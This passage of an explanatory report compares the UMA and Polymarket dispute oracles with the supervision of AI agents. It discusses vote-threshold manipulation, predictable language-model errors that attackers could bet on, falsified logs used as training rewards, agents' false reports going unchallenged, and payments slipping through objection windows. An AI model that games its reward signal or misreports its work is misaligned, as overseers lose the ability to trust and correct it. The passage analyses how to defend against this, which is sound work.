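The 95% threshold in the last row makes a correct report very hard to overturn, but it also means that anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can preserve the model's mistakes. Several of UMA's current voters may hold that much. The result also depends heavily on the error rate. In the test on disputed Polymarket questions described earlier, models disagreed with the final ruling in 10% to 29% of cases. If the true error rate is 20% and the threshold stays at 95%, the vulnerability is 0.19, about four times as high as planned.

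Gensyn acknowledges that language models make predictable mistakes, which an attacker could identify in advance and bet on. It leaves manipulated sources for later work and recommends wording questions precisely to avoid ambiguity. In its comparison with UMA, Gensyn also assumes that a UMA verdict needs only 50% of the votes, but UMA's documentation gives the threshold as 65%.

Polymarket is making it easier to replace UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket's new software can settle a market using UMA, Chainlink or other sources. The company tentatively planned to start using it for new markets on 2 November 2026.

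### What carries over to AI agents

A dispute like the one over Strategy's bitcoin could easily arise with the purchasing agent. Suppose the firm rewards the agent if an order "arrives by Friday". A lorry delivers the bearings on Friday evening, but the warehouse records them on Monday. The firm should decide which date counts before it trains the agent, because whoever decides afterwards can choose the result they want.

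The people who make such decisions should not gain from them. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's success has the same conflict of interest as a voter with a bet. A firm can deal with this more easily than UMA can, because it knows who its judges are, can replace them, and doesn't need to let anonymous people buy votes.

The incentive to corrupt a verdict grows with what depends on it. A warehouse log that decides a $20 refund may need little protection. If the developer uses the same log to reward the agent in thousands of training episodes, a way to falsify it becomes far more valuable. The log's past accuracy is then a poor guide to its future accuracy, as with FaithDetector.

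In other respects, agents are harder to supervise than markets. The loser of a bet will look for errors in the verdict, but there may be no one to dispute an agent's false report. UMA's voters also need public evidence, which an agent's work rarely leaves. A false verdict in a market costs some traders money once, whereas a reward based on a false verdict changes how the model behaves in later tasks.

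Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used Polymarket outcomes as training rewards in the 2025 experiment described earlier, but they were training a forecaster, not a deployed agent.

UMA's oracle has also helped control spending by online organisations, though not actions by AI agents, through software called the Optimistic Governor, which OpenZeppelin (2023) audited. An organisation publishes plain-language rules for using its funds, and anyone may propose a transaction. If nobody objects within a set period, anyone can carry it out. An objection immediately deletes the proposal, and the oracle can rule on whether the proposal broke the rules.

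A firm could put an AI agent's payments through the same process. But if the agent submits 1,000 payments overnight and the objection period ends before anyone starts work, they will all pass. Holding each payment until a manager approves it, as with the $45,000 order described earlier, would be safer but slower.
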